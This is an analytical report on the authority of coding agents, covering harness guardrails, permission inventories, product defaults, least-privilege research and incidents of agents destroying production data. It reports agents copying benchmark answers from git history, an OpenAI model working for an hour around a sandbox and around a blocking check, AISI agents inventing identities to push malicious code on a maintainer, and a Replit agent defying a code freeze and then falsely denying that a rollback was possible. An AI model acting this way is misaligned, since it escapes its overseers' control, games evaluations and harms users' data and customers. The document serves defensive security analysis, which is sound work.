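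Some agents also looked up the answers instead of working them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a study by Cursor, a code editor company, in which Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting retrieved the fix from git or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This account is second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model, though that model's score reportedly fell by a similar amount.

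For a security analyst, the copying is more informative than the scores because it shows that an agent may use anything its shell can reach, including things the task's designers never considered part of the task.

The scores also depend on more than the model. Cui and colleagues list Opus 4.8 at 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, while Cursor measured 87.1%. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the harness around the model, in February 2026. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS uses the same setup for every model to make the comparison fair. A high score on any of these benchmarks therefore reflects a model in a particular harness and environment, and does not show what else the agent changed while solving the task.

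### Whether strong models still need special commands

Mini-SWE-agent, a later release from the SWE-agent team, drops the special commands and offers only a shell. Each command runs in a new process, so a folder or variable set in one command doesn't carry over to the next. This removes one way for the loop over 400 files to start in the wrong folder. Mini-SWE-agent also adds each step to the conversation without collapsing older ones, so its transcript is close to a record of what the model saw. The small program is easier to inspect than SWE-agent, but the agent can still do anything the shell's account permits.

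Agentless, which Xia, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes most choices away from the model. The harness follows a fixed sequence. It asks the model to name the suspicious files, identify the functions and lines within them, and write several candidate patches. It then runs tests to choose among the patches. The model never picks a command, so it can't decide to open a database client and empty a table.

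However, its code still runs, so on the laptop the testing step would connect to production and place a fake order, as the ReAct agent's first turn did. A sequence designed to find a fault in the source code may also miss a problem caused by a setting. SWE-agent can investigate whatever clues it finds, which makes it better suited to an unfamiliar problem but harder to predict.

Cui and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on the value of special commands. They trained an open model to repair software, with one version using separate tools for searching, reading, editing, running shell commands and submitting, and the other using only the shell and a command to submit.

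| Benchmark | Separate tools (%) | Shell only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.8 | 62.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 39.3 | 38.6 |

The gaps amount to about eight tasks out of 500 and five out of 731, and even these may overstate the benefit of the interface. The training rewarded the agent for finding relevant files, and Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to the harness being worse at detecting from shell commands when the agent had found them. The model was also trained in each setup, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had only instructions and an example to learn SWE-agent's commands from.

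This is a single comparison, with a model that scores far below Opus 5. Still, the 7-point advantage in 2024 was large relative to the 11% that the plain shell solved, whereas one or two points is small now that it solves 62%. Special commands probably now make much less difference to whether a capable model fixes the bug. A developer who removes them for safety, or adds them for better logging, is unlikely to lose much performance.

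### Guardrails and boundaries

Yang and colleagues call the syntax check a guardrail, which can easily suggest that it is a security boundary. The check prevents a common kind of mistake, so the agent wastes fewer turns. A security boundary has to prevent an effect whichever command the agent uses, even if the agent makes a serious mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

Passing the check doesn't even show that code is correct. In another published transcript, the agent tried to repair Django, the framework the web shop uses. The harness rejected its edit because two names were undefined. The agent added the missing import and the harness accepted the edit. The agent then submitted it without running anything, and it didn't solve the task.

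Harmful code can be just as well formed. Suppose the agent adds this line to the shop's failing test:

```
Order.objects.all().delete()
```

If the file already imports `Order`, flake8 reports no errors. The harness keeps the edit and shows the updated file, and the next test run empties the production table.

The agent can also bypass the check altogether. SWE-agent's prompt allows any other shell command that doesn't need an interactive session, so the agent can change the file with `sed`, a standard text-editing program, and flake8 never runs. Each of the other limits has a similar gap:

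| Limit in SWE-agent | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 50 search results | Long lists filling the context | The shell's own search has no such limit |
| 100-line viewer | Whole files filling the context | `cat` prints the whole file |
| Syntax check | Broken Python from the edit command | Harmful code, other languages, edits through the shell |
| $4 budget per task | Endless, expensive runs | Everything the agent does before the money runs out |
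| Docker container | Most effects on the rest of the machine | Network access and deliberate escapes |

When a run reached its budget limit, the harness automatically submitted whatever edits the agent had made so far. This happened in 630 runs on the full benchmark, and only 20 of them solved the task. A half-finished patch just fails in a benchmark, but if the shop's harness merged one automatically, the patch might rename `price` in 200 of the 400 files and break the website. The analyst should find out what a product does with unfinished work when a run reaches a limit.

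The container is the only item in the table that is a security boundary. In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues warn that running a model's code on a personal computer could delete the user's files. They therefore ran each task in a temporary Docker container, which has its own files and processes but shares the machine's operating system kernel. They consider this less secure than hardware virtualisation, but adequate unless the code was deliberately written to exploit recent ways of escaping from containers.

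The container also allowed network access. While repairing requests, a Python package for contacting websites, the agent wrote a script that sent a request to a public test site and received a reply. That was a reasonable way to test the repair, but an agent in a similar container might reach the production database if it had the shop's settings file.

### What an analyst can log, and what the model has forgotten

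Special commands make it easier for the harness to record and check an agent's actions. For example, a call to an edit tool includes the name of the file it will change, while with a shell command the harness has to work this out from the text.

Cui and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to know which files their agent had read. Even with separate tools available, the agent could search and read through the shell, so their harness analysed both the shell commands and the output that the model saw. For edits, they used a more reliable method, computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the repository's contents before and after each action. If the hash changed, the action had changed the repository, whatever its command looked like. The developer could do the same on the laptop, but the hash would stay the same if the agent emptied the orders table, which is outside the repository.

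They also replayed each change in a second, isolated copy of the repository and ran the tests there to tell which action had repaired or broken something. Most of this happened while the agent was still working, and it delayed the end of a run by about two seconds on average. On the shop's live database, however, replaying an action would apply its effect twice.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software for agents should state the side effects and possible failures of each operation. The paper includes no experiments, but its proposal would have helped in the web shop. If the test command had come with a warning that it writes to whichever database the settings file names, the model and the developer would both have had a reason to check that file first. However, the warning would not have stopped the command from running.

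The interface can also remove evidence from the model's context. Suppose SWE-agent had worked on the shop's test and printed the settings file with its third command. By the ninth command, a line about omitted output would have replaced the production host name. The thought that the extra orders were left over from earlier tests would remain, because the harness collapses observations but keeps thoughts. The model can therefore keep a false belief after losing the evidence against it. Shortening the history this way raised the score from 15.0% to 18.0% in the 2024 experiments, so a better benchmark result does not show that the model still has the facts it needs to avoid harm.

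A developer who reads the complete log afterwards sees the host name and may wonder why the agent ignored it. The developer can find out only if the harness saved the exact context it sent to the model at each step, as well as the full output of each command. The final patch can't replace either record. In the repair to requests, the agent deleted its test script before submitting, so the patch doesn't show that it had contacted an outside website.

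## Listing what the agent can change under the user's account

Each SWE-agent experiment ran in a temporary container that held one repository and little else. A developer's laptop holds years of files, saved logins and running programs, and the operating system lets a coding agent running under the developer's account change most of them. An inventory of authority lists these things and how the agent can reach each one. It includes everything the account permits, even things the agent seems unlikely to touch, because nobody knows beforehand where the agent will look for the cause of a failing test.

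### From project files to remote services

The analyst can begin with the project's files, which almost every coding task changes. The edits stay on disk when the session ends, and colleagues receive them once the developer commits and shares them. Changes to files outside the project aren't committed with it, so they often go unreviewed. For example, an agent that can't install a package may clear a download cache that the developer's other projects also use, and git can't restore it.

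The agent can also stop and start processes. If another program occupies the network port that the shop's test server needs, a natural fix is to stop that program, which could be a local database with a colleague's demonstration data. Processes that the agent starts can outlast the session. When Li and colleagues tested how agents stop a background task, Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

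Configuration includes the settings that determine which version of Python a program uses or where it finds a database. An agent often changes these to get past an error. The change also affects every other program that reads the same settings, perhaps weeks later, when nobody remembers the session.

An agent can cause harm just by reading a credential. If it opens the shop's settings file to see which database a test uses, it also reads the password beside the host name. The harness adds the password to the context, sends it to the company that runs the model, and may keep it in the transcript. Anyone who later obtains the transcript could log in to the database until somebody replaces the password, even though no file in the project has changed.

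An agent needs a network connection to install packages or look up documentation. A laptop on a company network can usually reach internal services too, and some of these require no password because only the company's own machines can connect. Limiting the agent's web-fetching tool doesn't block this access. Anthropic warns that an agent with permission to run shell commands can still reach any address with standard programs such as curl.

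The last group is the remote services the credentials give access to, such as the cloud account, the production database and the site that hosts the repository. An agent might log in to one to find out why an update to the website failed. These services keep their state on other people's machines, so a change remains after the laptop is turned off and can affect every customer.

### Changes that work through other programs

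The agent can also cause a change indirectly, by running a program that makes it. Suppose one of the shop's tests checks that product photos upload correctly. The agent asks only to run the tests, and its command doesn't mention the cloud key, but the test runner has inherited the key from the terminal. The test loads the cloud provider's Python package, which looks for a key in the environment variables, finds the developer's and uploads a photo to the shop's real storage. The test then cleans up by deleting everything in the folder, including the photos on the live website.

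A change can also take effect on another machine. Many companies have a build server, which downloads the code after each change and follows a build file in the repository to test it and sometimes to update the website. The damage could happen like this:

1. The agent adds a line to the build file that empties the database before the tests, because doing so made the failing test pass.
2. The developer checks the repaired test, overlooks the extra line and sends both to the shared repository.
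3. The build server runs the line under its own account, with a database password that it holds for updating the website.
4. The production orders disappear, perhaps an hour after the developer closed the laptop.

Removing the production password from the laptop wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent only needed permission to edit one text file and the build server had the rest of the necessary access. Build servers often have more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a count of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had excess permissions.

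A change to a shell startup file on the laptop takes effect later, because the shell runs the commands in that file whenever the developer logs in or opens a new terminal. If the agent adds a line that sets an environment variable to the database address for the shop's tests, the line remains after the test passes and the session ends. At the next login, it sets the same address for every project that uses that variable, and a script for another client may connect to the wrong database.

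Even a read-only command can start other code. Git, for example, automatically runs small programs called hooks at certain moments. This is why Claude Code, in its Manual mode, asks the developer before it changes to a different folder and runs git there, although it runs many read-only git commands without asking. The inventory should list build files, startup files and hooks as programs, since they will later run with someone's permissions.

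### The agent's own settings

The agent's configuration files also belong in the inventory. They determine which commands run without approval, which outside tools the harness loads and which mode a session starts in. If the agent can write to them, a change it makes while fixing a test may give it broader permissions in the next session.

Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could write to their own settings files. All three could in bypass mode, which skips approval, and Gemini CLI could also do it in the mode that accepts edits automatically. The writes succeeded in all five runs of each of these combinations. The experiment does not show that the products would have adopted the changes.

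Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to a short list of protected paths, including the folder with its settings, unless the developer has made bypass mode available. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a settings file inside a project also can't start a session in bypass mode, so opening a stranger's repository isn't enough to turn off the approval prompts.

Permission files also grow through ordinary use. When a developer answers a prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the repository. A team can also share rules through version control, so one person's choice may apply to everyone on the team. The analyst should list the saved rules before the agent starts and check the list for changes after it finishes.

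### Separation inside the agent

A web browser runs each site's code in a separate process with few permissions, so a malicious page can't simply read the user's files. If coding agents were divided in a similar way, the analyst could list separately what each part can change. Li and colleagues looked for such divisions in October 2026 and found very few. The title of their paper, *Ring-0 by Default*, refers to the processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs.

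Li and colleagues examined Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT. They treat an agent as an operating system if it shares the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to those resources through a fixed set of tools, and keeps state that affects later sessions. All five agents meet these criteria. They then searched product documentation, source code and research papers for the agents' equivalents of the 116 textbook mechanisms.

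The researchers judged whether a protection was real by three criteria that James Anderson published in 1972. The protected program must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and people must be able to verify that it is correct. A rule in the prompt fails all three. The researchers labelled 26 mechanisms "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model obeying or on a check that another route bypasses. They consider this the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected. None of the eight mechanisms for identity and privilege had a full equivalent.

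In their experiments, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) could write outside the project exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs. Giving a risky subtask to a sub-agent therefore doesn't limit what can be changed unless the developer also restricts that sub-agent. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address was internal, but a shell command could reach an internal machine under all three harnesses.

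The method has limits. Li and colleagues didn't choose the mechanisms they tested at random from the 116. They tested particular product versions with a single model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, and without the interactive screens most developers see. Five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. When they call a mechanism missing, they mean they found no equivalent. They also didn't measure how often attacks succeed.

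The counts depend on how the textbooks divide the subject, and they give a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. Li and colleagues also focus on the inside of the agent, so putting the whole agent in a sandbox changes none of their verdicts. But a sandbox that hides the cloud key and the production database removes the two most dangerous entries from the shop's inventory, however the agent is built.

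### Default permissions in Claude Code and Codex

A product's default settings determine how much of the account's authority the agent can use without asking. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a preview, Claude Code still asked before every file write and shell command by default. By September 2026, it started in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so a second model, rather than the developer, reviewed many actions. Enterprise plans and sessions with an API key still started in Manual mode.

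As of June 2026, OpenAI's Codex by default turned network access off and ran the agent's commands in a sandbox that was enforced by the operating system and typically limited to the current project.

| Action | Claude Code, Manual (September 2026) | Claude Code, auto (September 2026) | Codex on a laptop (May and June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Asks the developer | Proceeds, except for protected paths | Typically proceeds inside the sandbox |
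| Run the tests | Asks, unless a saved rule allows it | A second model decides, unless a saved rule allows it | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Connect to the network | Asks before most connections | A second model reviews many requests | Blocked by the sandbox |
| Go beyond the usual limits | The developer can approve | The second model can approve | OpenAI sends the request to the developer by default |
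| Sandbox from the operating system | Optional | Optional | On |

In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model normally blocks production migrations and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. But it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read or the output of commands. In the web shop example, it could easily approve the command to run the tests, because the command looks harmless and the host name that shows otherwise is in the settings file. In Manual mode, the developer sees the same command and would have to remember where the settings point. Codex's default sandbox would stop the tests from reaching a remote database even if both the agent and the developer had forgotten.

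None of these defaults keeps secrets private. Claude Code allows many reads without asking, and Anthropic says auto mode permits reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords. In an interactive auto-mode session, Claude Code does ask before its file tools first read outside the project. OpenAI lets developers block reads of chosen files, such as local secrets, while still allowing edits to the project, but they have to set this up.

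Both companies also offer modes that remove most of these limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile with "danger" in its name that removes the local sandbox, and Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments. The analyst should therefore record the mode the agent actually runs in as well as the product's name.

### The web shop's inventory

The table below assumes that the agent has full access to the developer's account and no sandbox. The last column applies only to this repair, because an action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another (*SkillScope*, 2026).

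| Resource | How the agent reaches it | Lasting effect | Needed for this repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 source files | File tools and shell commands | Edits remain until someone reverses them | Yes, to read them and edit a few |
| Git history on the laptop | Git commands | Lost uncommitted work or altered history | Reading may help; changing it isn't necessary |
| Settings file | File tools; the shop's code also reads it | Every later run uses the changed database address | Only a copy that names a test database |
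| Production database | The password in the settings file | Lost or false orders, which affect customers | No; an empty test database is enough |
| Cloud account | The key in an environment variable | Deleted storage, new servers and their bills | No |
| Shared repository and build server | The developer's saved login | Colleagues get the change, and the server runs it | No; the developer can send the repair after checking it |
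| Startup file | Any process that can write to the home folder | Its commands run at each login | No |
| Other clients' projects | Shell commands outside the shop's folder | Lost or changed files, perhaps without a backup | No |
| Running programs | Commands that start or stop processes | Lost unsaved work, or a process that stays on | Only the test runner and a test database |
| Internet and internal services | Package installers and other network programs | New packages, or changes to a service | No, if the required packages are already installed |
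| Agent's settings, permission rules and memories | File tools and saved approvals | Different limits or instructions in later sessions | Reading them, but not changing them |

Only the first row requires permission to change something that existed before the session. The repair also needs a test database, which the developer can delete afterwards. The agent could also alter everything else the account can change, including all the customers' orders, but this task doesn't require that authority.

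The last column is still a judgement, but the developer can check it by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for instructions in a repository that ask for extra permissions. It blocks a requested operation, lets the agent do the task, and tests whether the result is acceptable. The developer could similarly remove the cloud key from the terminal and run the agent on a copy of the shop. If the repair passes the tests without the key, the agent didn't need it. The tests have to cover everything the task requires, or a permission may look unnecessary only because nobody tested what it was for.

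There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. A set is minimal if the agent can do the task with it but not after losing any one member. The shop's repair might have two:

$$M_1 = \{\text{edit code, run tests, start a local database}\}$$

$$M_2 = \{\text{edit code, run tests, connect to a hosted test database}\}$$

The repair works with either of the two database permissions, so there are two minimal sets of permissions, and neither contains the other. A developer who tests each permission separately would conclude that both are unnecessary, but removing both would make the repair impossible. The developer should therefore remove each unneeded permission before testing the next. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found competing minimal sets for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data in Microsoft's services, and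 for 3.2% of the Google tasks it examined.

### Whether agents leave extra access unused

Excess authority matters more because agents don't always choose the least privileged tool that can do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this by giving agents two tools that could each complete a task, one more privileged than the other. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of the 11 agents chose the more privileged tool unnecessarily in over 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios.

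Temporary failures made agents more likely to choose a more powerful tool than they needed, and instructions to use the weaker tool then helped only a little. In the web shop, an agent counting orders with a read-only database login might get a timeout and switch to the owner's login, although waiting a moment would have been enough. It could then delete orders as well as count them.

Agents may choose over-privileged tools partly because they aren't told how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested adding this information and found it more consistently effective when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. But an agent can still ignore the information, and can use the owner's login if it has it, so the paper recommends this only as an addition to enforcement outside the model.

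### The case for broad access

Many developers would object that an agent with so few permissions is of little use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an example of the problem. In an attack on a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a token that could only read one repository would have prevented the damage. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires write permission, and the one after that may involve another repository. A developer who has to create a new token for each task may well give up and create one that permits everything.

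In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three sets of permissions. The first gave the agents full administrator rights, open network access and writable files. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third and strictest also made most folders read-only and limited the network to 205 approved domains, chosen without reference to the tasks.

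Under the strictest rules, success rates fell for all twelve agents, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). The average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%, but the largest increases were mostly not in the agents whose success rates fell most. Grok 4.5, for example, had the smallest drop in success and the largest increase in cost. In the runs where Davidovich and colleagues examined the extra cost closely, nearly all of it came from agents building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source when they couldn't download them.

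The objection has some basis. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest rules because they required a forbidden action. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest rules. Most of that drop came from removing administrator rights, which an agent under an ordinary developer's account usually lacks anyway. The network and file limits then lowered the rate by another 1.8 percentage points.

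The remaining losses were also fairly predictable. For 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest rules, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, someone had to write a different solution, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A developer could run the shop's usual build and tests under the proposed limits before involving an agent. If they fail, the agent will probably struggle too.

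All the tasks come from one benchmark, and Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agent but didn't test how much security they provided. Their strictest rules also left files readable, so an agent could still have read a password. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure how much withholding the shop's cloud key or production password would hinder an agent.

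Another answer to the objection is to determine the agent's permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is now practical because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. However capable an agent becomes, it can't misuse a credential it never receives. But the developer's one-sentence request doesn't specify which files or services the repair will involve. In AuthBench, a benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models had to predict the required permissions before starting. They omitted some necessary permissions and included some unnecessary ones.

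For the web shop, the developer can remove much of the agent's excess access without predicting what each task will need. The developer can keep the production password out of every ordinary coding session and leave access to the 400 source files broad. For the occasional task that needs the live database, such as the move from euros to cents, the developer can give the agent a separate login and have a person watch it work.

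## Estimating the damage from mistakes and overreach on a live system

An agent with access to the live database can destroy orders even without an attacker. It may be wrong about the system, like the agent that mistook 48,212 real orders for leftovers from earlier tests. It may misread the developer's request to "clear out the old test orders" and delete every order older than a month. It may also overreach, which means taking a step nobody asked for because it helps finish the task. For example, if the test database is offline, the agent might use the cloud key to start a new server at the shop's expense.

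Looking at a few rows of the table could correct the wrong belief, and asking the developer would clear up the misreading. Neither step helps much against overreach, because an agent that overreaches may have understood both the system and the request.

People can also disagree about whether an outcome was a mistake. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful outcomes in coding tasks, counts an outcome as unintended only if the user didn't explicitly ask for it, a careful agent could have finished without it, and it violates a normal expectation of safety. The outcome must also come from a plausible misreading, an overgeneralisation or an excessive use of the control the user delegated. Trivial side effects and harmless choices of method don't count. A user may well want the agent to delete the temporary files it generated, but not unrelated files in the same folder.

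### Wrong beliefs about files and servers

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. The agent tried to create a folder, the command failed, and the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move the files into it one at a time. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the destination's name, so each file overwrote the one before it and only the last remained.

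When Gupta asked the agent to reverse the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. The AI Incident Database relays this second-hand from Gupta's technical analysis, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have exposed the error.

A larger loss began with a missing file. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses, and its website held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He managed its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what happened on the evening of 26 February, when he used Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS:

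1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing servers as missing and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
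3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent to use it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's destroy command, since this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev found that logical and let it continue.

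The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic database snapshots. If the state file had listed only the duplicates, the same command would have done what Grigorev wanted. He read the agent's announcement before the command ran, but he relied on the same wrong assumption, so reading it didn't prevent the deletion.

AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. He blames himself for delegating the commands and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

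### Steps that nobody asked for

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. The volume held the production database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds with a single request.

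This case combines overreach with a wrong belief. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume or look for tokens. When Crane, the company's founder, asked it to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. His title calls the answer a confession, but like the written reasoning in a transcript, it may not give the real cause. The agent also said it had broken its rules, although the rule it quoted prohibits destructive git commands and doesn't mention requests to a hosting company.

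Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that Railway recovered all the data soon afterwards. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the token in this case could do far more than manage web addresses.

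The data was recovered, but its loss had already disrupted the weekend's rentals. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. An estimate that counts only permanently lost data would leave out this disruption and put the damage at zero.

Explicit instructions don't reliably prevent such losses either. In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the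 live records because the development and live versions of the app shared a database, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

SaaStr says the agent acted after its queries came back empty, and then wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr calls this deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may not have known that a rollback was possible. The false claim nearly persuaded SaaStr to give up on data it later recovered. A developer who has just lost a database shouldn't rely on the same agent to say whether a backup exists.

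### Overreach in tests at OpenAI and AISI

The agents involved in these losses used whatever access they happened to have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that also worked against restrictions. OpenAI had trained the model to work on one problem for very long periods and was using it internally, with monitoring.

One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results publicly on GitHub as a pull request (a proposed change to a project). The model followed the contest's instructions. A sandbox blocked outside access, and the model spent about an hour getting past it, whereas earlier models had given up on the submission.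 A misreading of the conflicting instructions could explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it worked around the sandbox.

OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. If an agent on the laptop published a list of the shop's customers, deleting the page would likewise not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already seen it.

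In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI paused access to the model. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session instead of one action at a time.

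OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It rated the ones they missed as low severity. It gives no counts, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replay. In one missed case, several file searches had frozen, and the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end. The command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI's rating may be fair for a temporary machine, but on the developer's laptop the same command could stop a local database while it was saving an order.

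The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a clearer denominator. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

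In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

These percentages would badly mislead anyone who applied them to the web shop. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the task was to break into something. A faulty prompt also led the agent in some runs to conclude that there was no permitted solution, but this doesn't fully explain the overreach, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how far the agents believed the situation was real. Earlier the same month, OpenAI's models had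 attacked Hugging Face, an incident listed among the related headlines in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

### Rates in controlled studies

Ordinary programming tasks are closer to the shop's situation, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this makes overreach hard to measure. If the prompt states which actions are authorised, the agent can check its actions against that statement instead of inferring the limits. A benchmark also has to log every way an agent could exceed its scope, because any overreach the log misses looks like good behaviour.

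*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a benchmark with 500 harmless tasks, four agent products and six models, about 7,500 runs in all. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt included the authorised scope and in 17.1% when it did not. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

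The review takes the jump as a sign that the agent was matching a sentence instead of working out the limits of the task. A developer can also take it as a reason to include that sentence, since writing it takes little effort and seems to help. SaaStr's eleven warnings show that it won't always work.

Vague instructions produce much higher rates. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents requests for work on running systems that left open what to do, which object to do it to, or how much they could destroy, as "clean up the old test orders" does. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed something it shouldn't have, used a broader or more destructive operation than intended, or did both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The researchers chose these requests because they were incomplete, and the percentages leave out runs in which the agent took no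 action, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) looked for side effects in tasks that agents appeared to complete. On file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. Some removed the wrong file because they hadn't checked which other files depended on it. On tasks involving the wider system, agents altered the environment in up to 53% of cases, for example by installing packages or running `git checkout`, which can switch versions or discard uncommitted edits. Agents created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs.

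These are the worst results among the agents tested, and many of the side effects are minor. An extra test script takes seconds to delete. Running `git checkout` may be equally harmless, or it may destroy a day of the developer's uncommitted work. Most of these side effects would probably not meet *VeriHarm-Bench*'s requirement of a credible consequence, so a large part of the difference between 17%, 53% and 68% comes from what each study counted. The studies also count violations without estimating the damage from each, which an analyst needs as well.

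### From one step to an expected loss

The arithmetic is simple, though all the figures in this example are invented. Suppose each step the agent takes has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful change, and that the steps are independent. With a chance $p$ per step and $n$ steps, the chance of at least one harmful change is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An agent that gets 999 steps out of 1,000 right has a $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, chance of doing some damage in a session of 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps, which a long-running agent can easily take, the chance is 86%.

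Most of that damage may be easy to repair. The expected number of harmful changes in the short session is $np = 0.2$. Suppose 95% of them take an hour to repair and the other 5% cost 100 hours. The expected loss is then

$$0.2 \times (0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 100) = 1.19 \text{ hours}.$$

The developer can reduce this by making harmful changes rarer or by making more of them repairable:

| Invented scenario | Expected harmful changes | Repairable in an hour | Expected loss |
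|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.2 | 95% | 1.19 hours |
| Half as many harmful changes | 0.1 | 95% | 0.60 hours |
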